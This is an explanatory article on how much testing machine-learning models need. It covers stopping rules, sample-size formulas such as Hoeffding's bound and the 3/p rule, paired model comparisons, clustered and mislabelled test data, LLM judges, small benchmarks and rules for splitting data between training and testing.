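# How much testing is enough for machine-learning systems: stopping rules and the size of test sets

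## What testing a learned model can tell you

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples rather than hand-written rules. Developers collect inputs labelled with the correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in a general-purpose calculation until its outputs mostly match those answers. The result is called a learned model. The model has to be tested before anyone relies on it. In use, it will receive far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers need a stopping rule, which is a condition for deciding when they have tested enough. Ideally, they set this rule before testing starts.

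### A model that reads digits

The online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, in *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, explains why nobody writes rules by hand for recognizing digits. A 9 is roughly a loop with a stroke below it on the right, but there are too many exceptions to make that description precise. The textbook instead uses a 74-line program that contains no description of any digit. The program sets up a neural network, which is a chain of weighted sums, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to slightly reduce the error on the training examples. After training, the network correctly identifies more than 96% of new digits.

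Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the input dimension, which is the count of numbers in one input, is 784. The model size is the number of adjustable parameters in the model. 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, a lesson from a mathematics education site, examines a network that recognizes digits. It has 13,002 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and is right about 96% of the time. Its weights looked almost random, instead of showing the hoped-for pattern of one layer detecting short edges and the next assembling them into loops and strokes. When given pure noise, the network classified it as a 5 with as much confidence as it did a real 5.

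The network's parameters can all be inspected, but inspecting them does not reveal what it will do with a smudged 4. One has to run the network to find out. With ordinary software, a programmer can at least read the code and reason about an input that nobody has tried. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) describes ordinary code as built deductively and learned systems as generated inductively from data, so a fault can lie in the training examples as well as in the code.

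The model can't be tested on every possible image. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, the number of possible images is almost 1,900 digits long. Most of them are noise that no pen would produce, but there are still far too many legible ones to test. Each trial also needs a correct answer to compare with the output. A person can supply one for a digit in about a second, but in other applications the answer may be expensive or unknown. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) discusses this difficulty, usually called the oracle problem. The cost of obtaining answers is one reason to care about when to stop testing.

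### What an error rate refers to

A test set is a collection of examples with known correct answers that the developers kept out of training. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides the best-known test set for digits, with 10,000 test images alongside 60,000 training images. If a model misreads 400 of the 10,000, it has failed on 4% of the test set. A user wants to know a slightly different number, the error rate, which is the probability that the model is wrong on an input drawn at random from those it will receive in use.

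The 4% is an estimate of the error rate, and a confidence interval is a range, computed from the test results, that shows how far off the estimate may be. If the test were repeated many times with new samples, a stated share of the intervals, usually 95%, would contain the true error rate. The 95% interval runs from about 3.6% to 4.4% for 400 mistakes in 10,000 images, and from about 1% to 10% for 4 mistakes in 100.

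These figures assume random tests, with inputs drawn independently from the input distribution, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use. Software engineers call this distribution the operational profile. A model's error rate can change greatly when the distribution does, as the history of MNIST shows. The US standards agency NIST had collected handwritten digits from Census Bureau employees for training and from high-school students for testing. The employees wrote more neatly. In the early 1990s, recognisers with error rates below 1% on the employees' digits misread roughly 10% of the students'.

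LeCun and colleagues therefore mixed the two sources half and half, and made sure that no writer appeared in both the training set and the test set. An error rate measured on MNIST applies to that mixture, and a bank whose customers write like neither group should expect a different rate. The first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so a tester who stopped halfway would underestimate the error rate on the full set. The test images are also not fully independent. They come from about 250 people, and two sevens written by the same person tend to look alike, so 10,000 such images carry less information than 10,000 from different writers.

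A corner case is a rare input, or a rare combination of conditions, on which a system may fail, and test sets contain few of them. For 3Blue1Brown's network, a digit drawn too large, too small or off-centre is a corner case, because every training image was centred and scaled to a standard size. The MNIST test images were prepared the same way, so adding more of them would make the 96% estimate more precise but would not test the network on such digits.

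### Three purposes of testing

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks evaluators to settle why they are testing before they choose anything else. Its examples of purposes include comparing models and assessing the risk that a model helps with cyberattacks. The best-practice guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to pick a number of test items that balances cost against statistical power, the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. That number depends on what the tester is trying to learn.

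**Estimating an average.** A post office may want to know what share of digits its model will misread, so that it can hire enough people to deal with misrouted letters. It can stop testing once the confidence interval is narrow enough to settle how many people to hire. If the interval runs from 3.6% to 4.4% and any error rate in that range would require the same number of staff, testing another ten thousand images is unnecessary.

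When deciding between two models, only the difference in their error rates matters, and a larger difference takes fewer test examples to detect. LeCun and colleagues collected results that include a simple linear classifier with 12% errors and a network called LeNet-5 with 0.8%. A hundred or two images would normally be enough to tell which is better. The same results include a committee of 25 networks at 0.39% and a single six-layer network at 0.35%, or 39 mistakes against 35 on 10,000 images. If those two were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap of four or more at least one time in eight, however their mistakes overlapped, so the full test set is too small to rank them. A sensible rule for comparisons therefore stops testing when one model is ahead by more than luck would plausibly explain, or when any remaining difference is too small to matter. Without the second condition, a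 tester with two equally good models might go on indefinitely.

A comparison of two models also depends on which questions it is meant to cover. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark (a standard public test set) from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain, because a different selection of questions could have given different scores. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence that they differ on the wider population remains weak.

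**Ruling out or finding rare failures.** A high average score can hide the failures that matter most. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, point out that a system with 99% accuracy may have severe weaknesses in the remaining 1%. The usual score counts every example equally, so a missed stop sign lowers it by the same amount whether or not a cyclist is in the picture.

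If a bank reads a million digits a day, and one in 100,000 has a stray pen stroke that makes the model read a 1 as a 7, the bank will misread about ten amounts a day. A test set of 10,000 random digits has only about one chance in ten of containing even one such image, so the test will most likely miss the problem. To rule out failures above a tolerable rate, a tester needs a run without failures long enough that a model that exceeded that rate would very probably have failed. Butler and Finelli judged in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the amount of testing needed becomes exorbitant for software on which lives depend.

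Finding rare failures is a different task from bounding their rate. The tester deliberately chooses inputs the model may get wrong, such as smudged digits, crossed sevens and digits pushed into a corner, and has no natural sample size to aim for. Testers often use coverage instead, which is the share of a list of situations that the tests have exercised. A stopping rule based on coverage depends on how good the list is.

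### How software testers decided when to stop

The question of how much testing is enough is much older than learned models. *An Empirical Stopping Rule for Debugging and Testing Computer Software* (Forman and Singpurwalla, 1977) proposed a rule based on a probability model of software failure. Two years later, Glenford Myers published the first edition of *The Art of Software Testing*, which became a classic textbook and reached a third edition (Myers, Sandler and Badgett, 2011).

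In the second edition of *The Art of Software Testing*, Myers argues that the two most common completion criteria are meaningless and counterproductive. Testers stop when the scheduled time runs out or when all the existing tests pass. A tester can meet the first criterion by doing nothing, and meeting the second shows little unless the tests were good. Myers also objects on psychological grounds that people pursue the goals they are given, so a tester who can stop once everything passes will unintentionally favour tests that are unlikely to expose errors. This objection applies to learned models with little change, because a developer who is free to choose the digits can reach a perfect score by choosing neat ones.

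Neither habit has disappeared. A later textbook, *Software Testing*, lists running out of time first among its possible answers to when to stop testing, and calls it "all too common". Tsui, Karam and Bernal (2022), in *Essentials of Software Engineering*, still give the simple answer that testing stops when all planned tests have run and all the problems found are fixed. They concede that schedules interfere, and suggest watching whether the number of newly discovered problems settles near zero.

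The statistical alternative bases testing on how the software will be used. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) ask the customer and the developer to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure, the operational profile, a target failure rate and a confidence level. Testers then choose test cases in the proportions of the profile, record the running time between failures, and continue until they can conclude from a fitted statistical model, at the agreed confidence, that the software has met the target. In the paper's worked example, testers had seen 98 failures in about 11 hours of processor time and had been repairing the faults as they went. The estimated failure rate was then 0.85 per hour, and with 95% confidence no higher than about 1.5. The same calculation gave a most likely remaining test time of five hours and an upper limit of ten, which a manager can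 use for planning.

Musa and Ackerman would set the target where the combined cost of testing and later failures is lowest. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) describes how Dalal and Mallows built this trade-off into their 1988 stopping rule, under which testing should end at the point that minimises expected loss.

Myers and the statisticians value random tests differently because they have different goals. The third edition of *The Art of Software Testing* judges methods by how many errors they are likely to detect, and calls random-input testing the least effective of all. Musa and Ackerman want to measure how often the software fails, and their procedure depends on random tests. *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1997) distinguishes debug testing, which seeks out failures, from operational testing, which imitates normal use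 and waits for failures to occur. It reports cases in which each gives the more reliable program after repairs. A method that exposes failures very well can still spend its effort on trivial ones that users would almost never meet. Operational testing depends on an assumed profile that has to resemble real use.

Machine learning routinely uses part of the statistical approach. A held-out test set is in effect an operational test, at least when it resembles the inputs the model will receive. But there is usually no stopping rule, because whoever assembled the data chose the size of the test. LeCun and colleagues, for example, built a test set of 60,000 images and put 10,000 of them on their website, without giving a statistical reason for either number.

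Anyone who wants a better reason than that has to answer two questions. The first is how many tests are enough for the purpose at hand, and whether a tester may look at the results along the way and stop early. The second is whether the test should grow with the model or with the problem, since a larger model has more parameters that could be wrong and an input with more dimensions can vary in more ways. Researchers nevertheless used the same 10,000 digits to measure a linear classifier with fewer than 8,000 parameters and a six-layer network with about 12 million.

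## Theory: how many random tests one finished model needs

*The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments*, published in the Bell System Technical Journal in March 1962, described the popular way to test a recognition machine, which was to run it on patterns not used in its design and take the share it got wrong as its probability of error. The paper then examined how good this estimate is and how it improves as the sample grows. For a finished model, meaning one whose parameters no longer change, both questions can be answered with the arithmetic of coin flips.

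### Each test is a coin flip

Once the 12 million parameters of the six-layer digit network are fixed, the network is either right or wrong on each possible image. The error rate, p, is the probability of drawing an image it gets wrong. A random test draws one image and records whether the network is right or wrong, so it is like flipping a coin that lands on "wrong" with probability p.

The group of misread images may have a very complicated shape in a space of 784 dimensions, but the chance that a random test image is misread depends only on the group's total probability, p. A far smaller linear classifier with the same p would produce test results with exactly the same statistics. The argument also covers a language model that answers the same question differently each time, provided that every test uses a fresh random question and one fresh answer.

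This calculation applies only if the model is finished before anyone looks at the test results. If developers try many models on one test set and keep the best, their choice depends on those results, and a different calculation is needed.

### From Hoeffding's inequality to a sample size

Suppose a tester runs n random tests and the model fails on a share p̂ of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that p̂ lies far from p:

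P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To prove the bound, let S be the number of mistakes minus its expected value, np. For any positive t, the chance that S reaches nε is at most e^(−tnε) times the average of e^(tS), because a positive quantity that is often large must have a large average. Since the tests are independent, that average is a product of n factors, one per test. Each factor is at most e^(t²/8), because a test adds either 0 or 1 to the number of mistakes. The bound is then e^(−tnε + nt²/8), which is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same argument bounds the chance that S is −nε or lower, which adds the factor of 2.

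A tester who accepts a probability δ of being off by ε or more needs 2e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ. Dividing by 2 and taking logarithms gives −2nε² ≤ ln(δ/2), and rearranging gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so n is 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 tests. Halving the margin quadruples the number of tests. Raising the confidence to 99% at the same one-point margin increases it only to about 26,500.

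The formula does not include input dimension, model size or the amount of training data. R-bloggers' *What is a Good Test Set Size?* (2021) makes the point about training data for a more general version of the formula. If each test yields a score between 0 and U instead of right or wrong, the required n grows by a factor of U². In the article's example, the score is a penalty for misplaced confidence that can reach 14, and a margin of 0.1 takes 36,152 test rows.

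Hoeffding's bound holds for every p and every n, so it is conservative. A single test has variance p(1 − p), so the average of n independent tests has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For large n, p̂ is approximately normally distributed and falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p about 95% of the time. Setting that distance equal to the margin ε gives the normal approximation n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/ε². The worst case is p = 50%, where a margin of one percentage point requires 9,604 tests. At an error rate of 4%, about 1,500 are enough for the same margin.

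Published figures for the same problem can differ because they are calculated for slightly different questions. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) gives roughly 15,000 examples using Hoeffding's inequality and 10,000 using the normal approximation. The 15,000 matches the one-sided version of the bound, which covers only the case where the true error rate is higher than the measured one.

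### Why better models need larger tests

A margin of one percentage point is of little use for a model that is wrong 0.2% of the time. Someone who has to budget for its mistakes would want to know the error rate to within, say, 10% of its own value. Setting ε = 0.1p in the normal approximation gives n ≈ 384 × (1 − p)/p. That is about 1,540 tests at 20% error, 18,800 at 2% and 192,000 at 0.2%. (Hoeffding's bound would demand 46 million in the last case, because it allows for the variance of a model that is wrong half the time.)

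Model size therefore matters indirectly, through the error rate. Larger models often make fewer mistakes, and a lower error rate takes more tests to measure with the same relative precision. A small model with the same error rate would need as many tests. The linear classifier, with a 12% error rate, needs about 2,800 digits for this relative precision, and the six-layer network, with 0.35%, needs about 109,000. The network made 35 mistakes on the 10,000 digits of MNIST, which is compatible with any error rate from about 0.25% to 0.49%.

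The precision depends mainly on the number of errors observed. The three cases above all require between 300 and 400. Speaker-recognition researchers have long used a cruder standard, Doddington's Rule of 30, which requires at least 30 errors. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013) reports that the rule works well in practice when applied separately to missed speakers and false alarms. With 30 errors, the 95% margin is still roughly 36% of the measured error rate in either direction.

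*What size test set gives good error rate estimates?* (Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues, 1998) recommends a size for handwriting test sets that falls between these. If the expected error rate is p, the test set should have at least 100/p independent characters, enough to produce about 100 mistakes. For an error rate of about 1%, that means at least 10,000 characters, for example 100 from each of 100 writers. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is then no worse than 1.25 times the measured one. A count of 100 has a standard deviation of about 10, so the true rate could plausibly be some 20% above the measured one, which is slightly less than the 25% the rule allows.

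One drawback of the rule is that the tester must guess p before choosing n. A pilot test or results from earlier models will usually give a good enough guess. If p turns out to be a tenth of the guess, the test will yield about 10 mistakes instead of 100, and the estimate will be rough.

### Tests with no failures

A tester who only needs to rule out a failure rate can manage with far fewer tests than one who wants to measure it. If the model fails with probability p, it passes one random test with probability 1 − p and passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester wants this to be at most 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so

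n ≈ 3/p

To rule out a misreading that affects one digit in 100,000, such as reading a 1 as a 7 because of a stray pen stroke, the bank must test 300,000 random digits without seeing such an error. The same formula, with miles in place of digits, is used to estimate how far a driverless car must drive to show that it is safe.

| Error rate | Tests to measure it to within 10% of its value | Mistakes expected in those tests | Failure-free tests to rule it out |
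|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,540 | 307 | 14 |
| 2% | 18,800 | 376 | 149 |
| 0.2% | 192,000 | 383 | 1,497 |

Good models often fail the smaller test, which requires 3/p runs without a failure, where p is the tolerable failure rate. A model that fails at half that limit passes only about 22% of the time, and one that fails at a tenth of the limit passes about 74% of the time. A developer can expect to pass only if the model's failure rate is far below the limit.

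A plan that allows one failure needs about 4.7/p tests, and the tester has to choose it in advance. If the tester starts with the zero-failure plan and extends it to 4.7/p tests after seeing one failure, the model gets a second chance to pass, and the probability of passing a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Sequential tests, covered later, account for this kind of repeated checking.

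### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models are tested on the same items, only the items that exactly one model gets right help show which is better. Items that both get right or both get wrong don't change the difference between their scores. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin flip. The tester can use McNemar's test to check whether one model has won too many disagreements for luck to explain. At the usual 5% level, six disagreements that all favour one model are significant, and so are ten that split nine to one, but ten that split eight to two are not.

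The sample size depends on how often such disagreements occur. Let d be the share of items on which exactly one model is right, and Δ the difference in error rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the tester needs about

n ≈ 7.85 × (d − Δ²)/Δ²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the first number setting the rate of false alarms and the second the 80% chance of success. Suppose the error rates are 4% and 5%. If the models make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 8.6% of items and the test needs about 6,700. If they mostly stumble on the same items and disagree on only 2%, about 1,600 will do.

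If the two best MNIST models really had error rates of 0.39% and 0.35%, telling them apart would take about 20,000 test digits in the most favourable case, where the worse model also misreads every digit that the better one misreads. If their mistakes were independent, it would take about 360,000.

Some published test sizes are large enough only if the two systems being compared make many of the same mistakes. In *Intelligent Testing In ASR*, a blog post by a speech-recognition developer, Shmyrev (2010) cites a table in the 1998 paper by Guyon and colleagues as showing that 13,000 words are enough to compare two recognisers at 10% error that differ by half a percentage point. Under the paired calculation, that difference is significant on 13,000 words only if the recognisers disagree on fewer than about 8.5% of them. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on about 18%.

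Two models with the same error rate are not necessarily interchangeable, because they can make different mistakes. The University of Groningen's *Confidence limits for a recognition rate p* gives the extreme example of two recognisers that each get half the characters right, but opposite halves. A good enough combination of the two would make no mistakes.

A language model's answers to the same question vary from one run to the next. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates this variance from the variance due to the choice of questions. Asking each question K times and averaging the scores divides the answer variance by K but does not reduce the variance due to question choice. In Miller's worked example, which assumes no answer variance, detecting a three-point difference with 80% probability takes 969 questions. The paper therefore advises that new benchmarks have at least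 1,000. With the answer variance Miller uses elsewhere in the paper and one right-or-wrong answer per question, the same formula gives about 3,900 questions.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of language models and found that answer noise typically exceeds question noise in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half need a gap of 11 points to differ significantly if the analyst ignores the pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. An evaluator who can't add more problems can therefore still detect smaller differences by running the existing ones several times and averaging the results.

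### What breaks the formulas

All of these calculations assume independent draws from the right distribution, with correct answers to compare against. 37steps, a website on pattern recognition, calls the conditions obvious but often neglected. It also warns against collecting test cases at one site, such as a single hospital, for a system that others will use. When the conditions fail, a test usually looks more precise than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. (A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate.)

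**Clustered examples.** Ten questions about one passage of text are not ten independent tests, since a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but allowing for the clusters raised it to 1.34. Because precision improves with the square root of the sample size, the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction raised the standard error by just 10%. The loss of precision depends on how alike the results within each passage are, as well as on the number of questions per passage.

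By a common approximation, n items in clusters of m give as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent items, where ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. The MNIST test set has about 40 digits from each of 250 writers, so if the correlation were 0.02, its 10,000 digits would give as much information as about 5,600 independent ones.

The approximation also helps explain an old disagreement. Guyon, Haralick and colleagues (1997), in *Data Sets for OCR and Document Image Understanding Research*, describe how the UNIPEN project assembled a shared database of pen-on-tablet handwriting. By their formula for independent characters, a test set needed fewer than 10,000. The handwriting experts who had donated the data wanted at least 100 writers with 1,000 characters each, or 100,000 in total. The experts would be right if the correlation within each writer were only 0.01, because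 100,000 such characters are equivalent to about 9,100 independent ones. At that correlation, characters from the same 100 people could never be equivalent to more than 10,000 independent ones, so a tester who needed more would have to add writers.

**Wrong labels.** If 1% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a model with a true error rate of 0.2% will appear to fail about 1.2% of the time. Adding more tests with equally bad labels only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. The problem is worse for better models, since label errors make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

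The problem has grown now that many evaluators use one language model to grade another. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated biased AI judges and found that standard tests on their raw scores often indicate differences that do not exist, even when the judges agree closely with human graders. On five-point scales, false findings were most frequent at values of 0.80 to 0.90 on several common agreement measures, a range researchers conventionally call almost perfect.

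Arawjo recommends having people grade a random subset, estimating the judge's bias from those grades, and including the uncertainty of that estimate in the final interval. The gain from adding AI grades can be modest. With 30 human grades and 300 AI grades per model, a judge at the low end of what researchers call substantial agreement adds the equivalent of about 17 human grades.

**Many subgroups.** A large test set may contain few of the cases of interest. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that looks for a psychological theme present in 300 of 2,000 texts. Only those 300 texts can be used to estimate the share of occurrences it finds. If it finds 88% of them, the 95% interval runs from about 84% to 91%. With only 30 occurrences, the interval would run from 72% to 96%.

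A tester who wants a margin for every subgroup needs more tests per subgroup, because each extra interval is another chance to be wrong. For all k intervals to hold at once with 95% confidence, the tester replaces δ by δ/k in Hoeffding's formula. With 20 subgroups and a margin of one point, this raises the number of tests per subgroup from 18,400 to 33,400, or nearly 670,000 in total. Most of the increase in the total comes from having 20 groups to measure. If one group supplies only 1% of the inputs, random sampling would need over three million tests to include enough inputs from that group, so it makes more sense to sample the group separately and weight the results afterwards.

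**Inputs that shift after testing.** A confidence interval applies to the error rate on the kinds of input the model received at the time of the test. Suppose a model misreads 1% of digits, and 5% of the mail then starts to come from people whose writing it misreads 10% of the time. Its error rate rises to 1.45%, outside the interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.2% that 10,000 tests would have given. If new kinds of input replace a share s of the old ones, the error rate can rise by almost s. No initial sample size protects against this, so the tester has to keep sampling after the model is in use.

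### Small benchmarks

The normal approximation is excellent for 10,000 digits, but many recent benchmarks are much smaller because good questions are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point to a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to produce, and to FrontierMath, whose roughly 300 problems fall into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. (The CLT in the title is the central limit theorem, the result behind the bell curve.)

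Simulations of tens of thousands of small benchmarks, where the model's true accuracy was known, measured how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. It fails most plainly when a model gets everything right, because the estimated variance is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, implying that the model can never fail.

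The Wilson interval avoids this. The normal approximation uses the variance at the observed error rate, whereas Wilson's method calculates the variance at each possible true error rate and keeps the rates that make the observed result unsurprising. For 4 mistakes in 100 tests, the normal approximation gives an interval from 0.2% to 7.8%, and Wilson's method gives 1.6% to 9.8%. When there are no mistakes, the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), with z = 1.96, so a model that correctly answers all 20 questions in a test could have an error rate as high as 16%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson intervals because many of the rates it reports are close to zero.

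Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's method or a simple Bayesian one, which starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and then updates on the test results. For the model with 20 correct answers, the Bayesian interval also has an upper limit of about 16% for the error rate. They found that the bootstrap, a popular method that draws repeated samples from the test results, is unreliable at these sizes. If the test results contain no mistakes, none of the samples drawn from them will either.

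Opinions differ more on paired comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian method for these too, but in Arawjo's later simulations, with 15 to 100 items, Bonett and Price's adjusted version of the normal formula had better worst-case coverage and ran much faster. Arawjo's software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items. For benchmarks with thousands of independent questions, the choice of method hardly matters, and Miller's simpler formulas are adequate.

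## Theory: where model size and input dimension enter the calculation

The formulas for testing a finished model do not include model size or input dimension, but they matter for some related questions, such as how to divide a fixed number of examples between training and testing, whether a developer can guarantee a model's performance from its training results alone, and how many random software tests it takes to run all the code that users will reach.

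### Dividing a fixed stock of examples

If a developer has 1,100 labelled examples and can't get more, every example kept for testing is unavailable for training. Moving examples from the test set to the training set usually improves the model but makes the estimate of its performance less precise. The best split depends on how much the model gains from extra training data, and models with more parameters tend to gain more.

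Isabelle Guyon of AT&T Bell Laboratories turned this trade-off into a scaling law in 1997. According to *Sample Observed Effects* (2021), the share of examples set aside for validation, which developers use to choose between candidate models, should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of adjustable parameters. A model with four times as many parameters as another should have half the validation share. The test-set rule that Guyon and colleagues published a year later, which calls for enough examples to observe about 100 mistakes, doesn't depend on the number of parameters because it applies to a finished model.

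Kearns (1997), in *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, analysed a procedure in which a developer trains models of increasing size on one part of the data and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the rest. The bound on the chosen model's error is the sum of the lowest error that a model of a given size could reach, a penalty for training on limited data, and a penalty for choosing between models on limited data. Holding back more examples raises the first penalty and lowers the second.

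Kearns worked through an example where the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer alternates between yes and no over equal segments of that range. With 10,000 examples, the approximate formula gives a best held-out share of about 52% for 10 segments and 23% for 500. Kearns warns that the exact figures mean nothing, because the derivation simplifies the constants, but expects the direction to be right. The input dimension is one throughout, so the best share falls only because the pattern becomes more complicated.

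The experiments used 5,000 examples, and each label had a 30% chance of being flipped. For 10 segments, any held-out share between 10% and 50% worked about equally well, but for 100 segments, 50% was clearly too much. A share of about 10% was nearly optimal at every level of complexity Kearns tried, and any decline in the best share was too small to confirm. A developer who doesn't know how complicated the pattern is could therefore use 10% without losing much, at least on problems like this one.

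### The √p rule

Joseph (2022), in *Optimal Ratio for Data Splitting*, derived an exact ratio for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. In this derivation p is the number of parameters (not the error rate), N the total number of examples, γ the share used for testing and σ² the variance of the noise in the data. The aim is to minimise the average of the squared test result, where the test result is the model's mean squared error on the test set. That average is high if the model predicts badly, and also if the result varies a lot from one split to another. For large N it is approximately

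σ⁴ × [1 + 2p/(N(1 − γ)) + 2/(Nγ)]

The term with p accounts for estimating p parameters from N(1 − γ) training examples, and the last term accounts for having only Nγ test examples. Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives p/(1 − γ)² = 1/γ². Taking square roots gives (1 − γ)/γ = √p, so the best ratio of training to test examples is √p to 1, and the test share is 1/(√p + 1).

With 9 parameters, the ratio of training to test examples is 3 to 1, so 275 of the 1,100 examples go to testing. With 100 parameters, the ratio is 10 to 1, which leaves 100 for testing. The larger model needs more of the data for training, so its test set is smaller even though its error is no easier to measure. At the same noise level, an estimate from 100 test examples has a standard error about 1.7 times as large as one from 275.

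In practice nobody knows the right p. For a dataset on the strength of concrete, Joseph built a large set of candidate features from eight measurements, and a standard selection method kept 41 features. With p = 41, the formula gives a test share of 13.5%, which Joseph lowered to 10% because the true relationship probably needs more terms. Four learning methods all had larger errors when trained on half the data instead of 90%, and two swapped places in the ranking.

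The rule gives an absurd answer when applied literally to a large neural network. For the six-layer digit network with about 12 million parameters, the ratio of training to test images is roughly 3,500 to 1, which leaves only about 20 of the 70,000 images in MNIST for testing. A network with a 0.35% error rate would get all 20 right about 93% of the time, and many worse networks would often do the same. Joseph suggests that the effective number of parameters in such models could be small, because training heavily restricts the parameters. But the proof covers only linear regression, and Joseph leaves the use of an effective parameter count to future research.

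### Why published ratios disagree

Other researchers have solved much the same problem and reached very different ratios, mostly because they had different goals for the test. Afendras and Markatou (2015), in *Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators*, minimised only the variance of the error estimate. For linear regression with squared error, they found that half the data should go to training, whatever its distribution.

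Dubbs (2021), in *Test Set Sizing Via Random Matrix Theory*, wanted the measured error to be as close as possible to the noise in the data, which is the error that a perfect model would have. Dubbs calls this criterion integrity. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and uses random matrix theory, which describes the behaviour of large tables of random numbers, to work out the average effect of training on one part of the data and testing on the other. For N examples with n input values each, of which k are for training, the quantity to minimise is approximately

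n(n + 2)/k² + 2/(N − k)

in units of σ⁴. The first term comes from the imperfect model and the second from the limited test. When N is much larger than n, the minimum is near k = (n(n + 2))^(1/3) × N^(2/3). Input dimension appears explicitly here because a linear model has one parameter per input value, so a higher dimension also means a larger model.

More inputs call for more training data, as in Joseph's rule, but here the training set grows more slowly than the total dataset size N, so nearly all of a very large dataset should go to testing. The table compares the recommendations for a linear regression with 10 parameters, using the more accurate version of Dubbs's formula.

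| Rule | What it aims for | Test share of 10,000 examples | Test share of 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph | Low prediction error that varies little between splits | 24% | 24% |
| Afendras and Markatou | Least variance in the error estimate | 50% | 50% |
| Dubbs | Measured error close to the noise in the data | 80% | 95% |

A 10-parameter model trained on 48,000 of a million examples has learned almost everything it can, so Dubbs's criterion assigns the remaining examples to the test set. Joseph's criterion still gives weight to each tiny improvement in the model.

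On real data, the split mattered most when examples were scarce. For a liver-cancer dataset with 165 rows and 49 features, Dubbs's formula puts 85% of the rows in the training set. This split gave an average test error of 0.29, compared with 1.31 when the model trained on half the rows. For a naval engineering dataset with 11,934 rows and 16 features, the formula puts only 24% of the rows in the training set, and the resulting error was within half a percent of the error from training on 75%.

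Dubbs (2025), in *Test Set Sizing for the Ridge Regression*, found practically the same split for a version of linear regression that penalises large weights. The best split also depends on the criterion in conformal prediction, which uses held-out calibration data to attach error margins to individual predictions. For linear regression, *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that minimising bias requires training and calibration sets of similar size, whereas minimising mean squared error requires the training set to grow only as the square root of the calibration set's size.

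McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, replace the single formula with a procedure run on a particular dataset. It measures how prediction error rises as the training set shrinks, adds a penalty for how uncertain the test result would be at each test size, and picks the size with the lowest total. The penalty depends on the noise level in the data, which is rarely known, so the researcher tries several assumed levels.

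One of their examples predicts the age of abalone, a shellfish, from eight measurements on each of 4,177 animals. The best test set had between about 200 and 950 animals for a linear model, and between about 150 and 450 for a random forest, a more flexible method that averages many decision trees. Cutting the training set from nearly all the animals to half of them raised the linear model's squared error by 0.4% and the random forest's by 9%, so the random forest loses more accuracy when animals are moved from training to testing. The common 80/20 split would put 835 animals in the test set, too many for the random forest at every noise level they plotted.

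The random forest also usually needed the smaller test set on the other four datasets, although the order was reversed for a diabetes dataset at the lowest assumed noise. The assumed noise often mattered more than the choice of model. On the concrete data that Joseph also used, the best test set for the linear model ranged from 44 to 299 of the 1,030 samples, depending on the assumed noise. A researcher who has no idea how noisy the data are will therefore get only a rough answer from this procedure.

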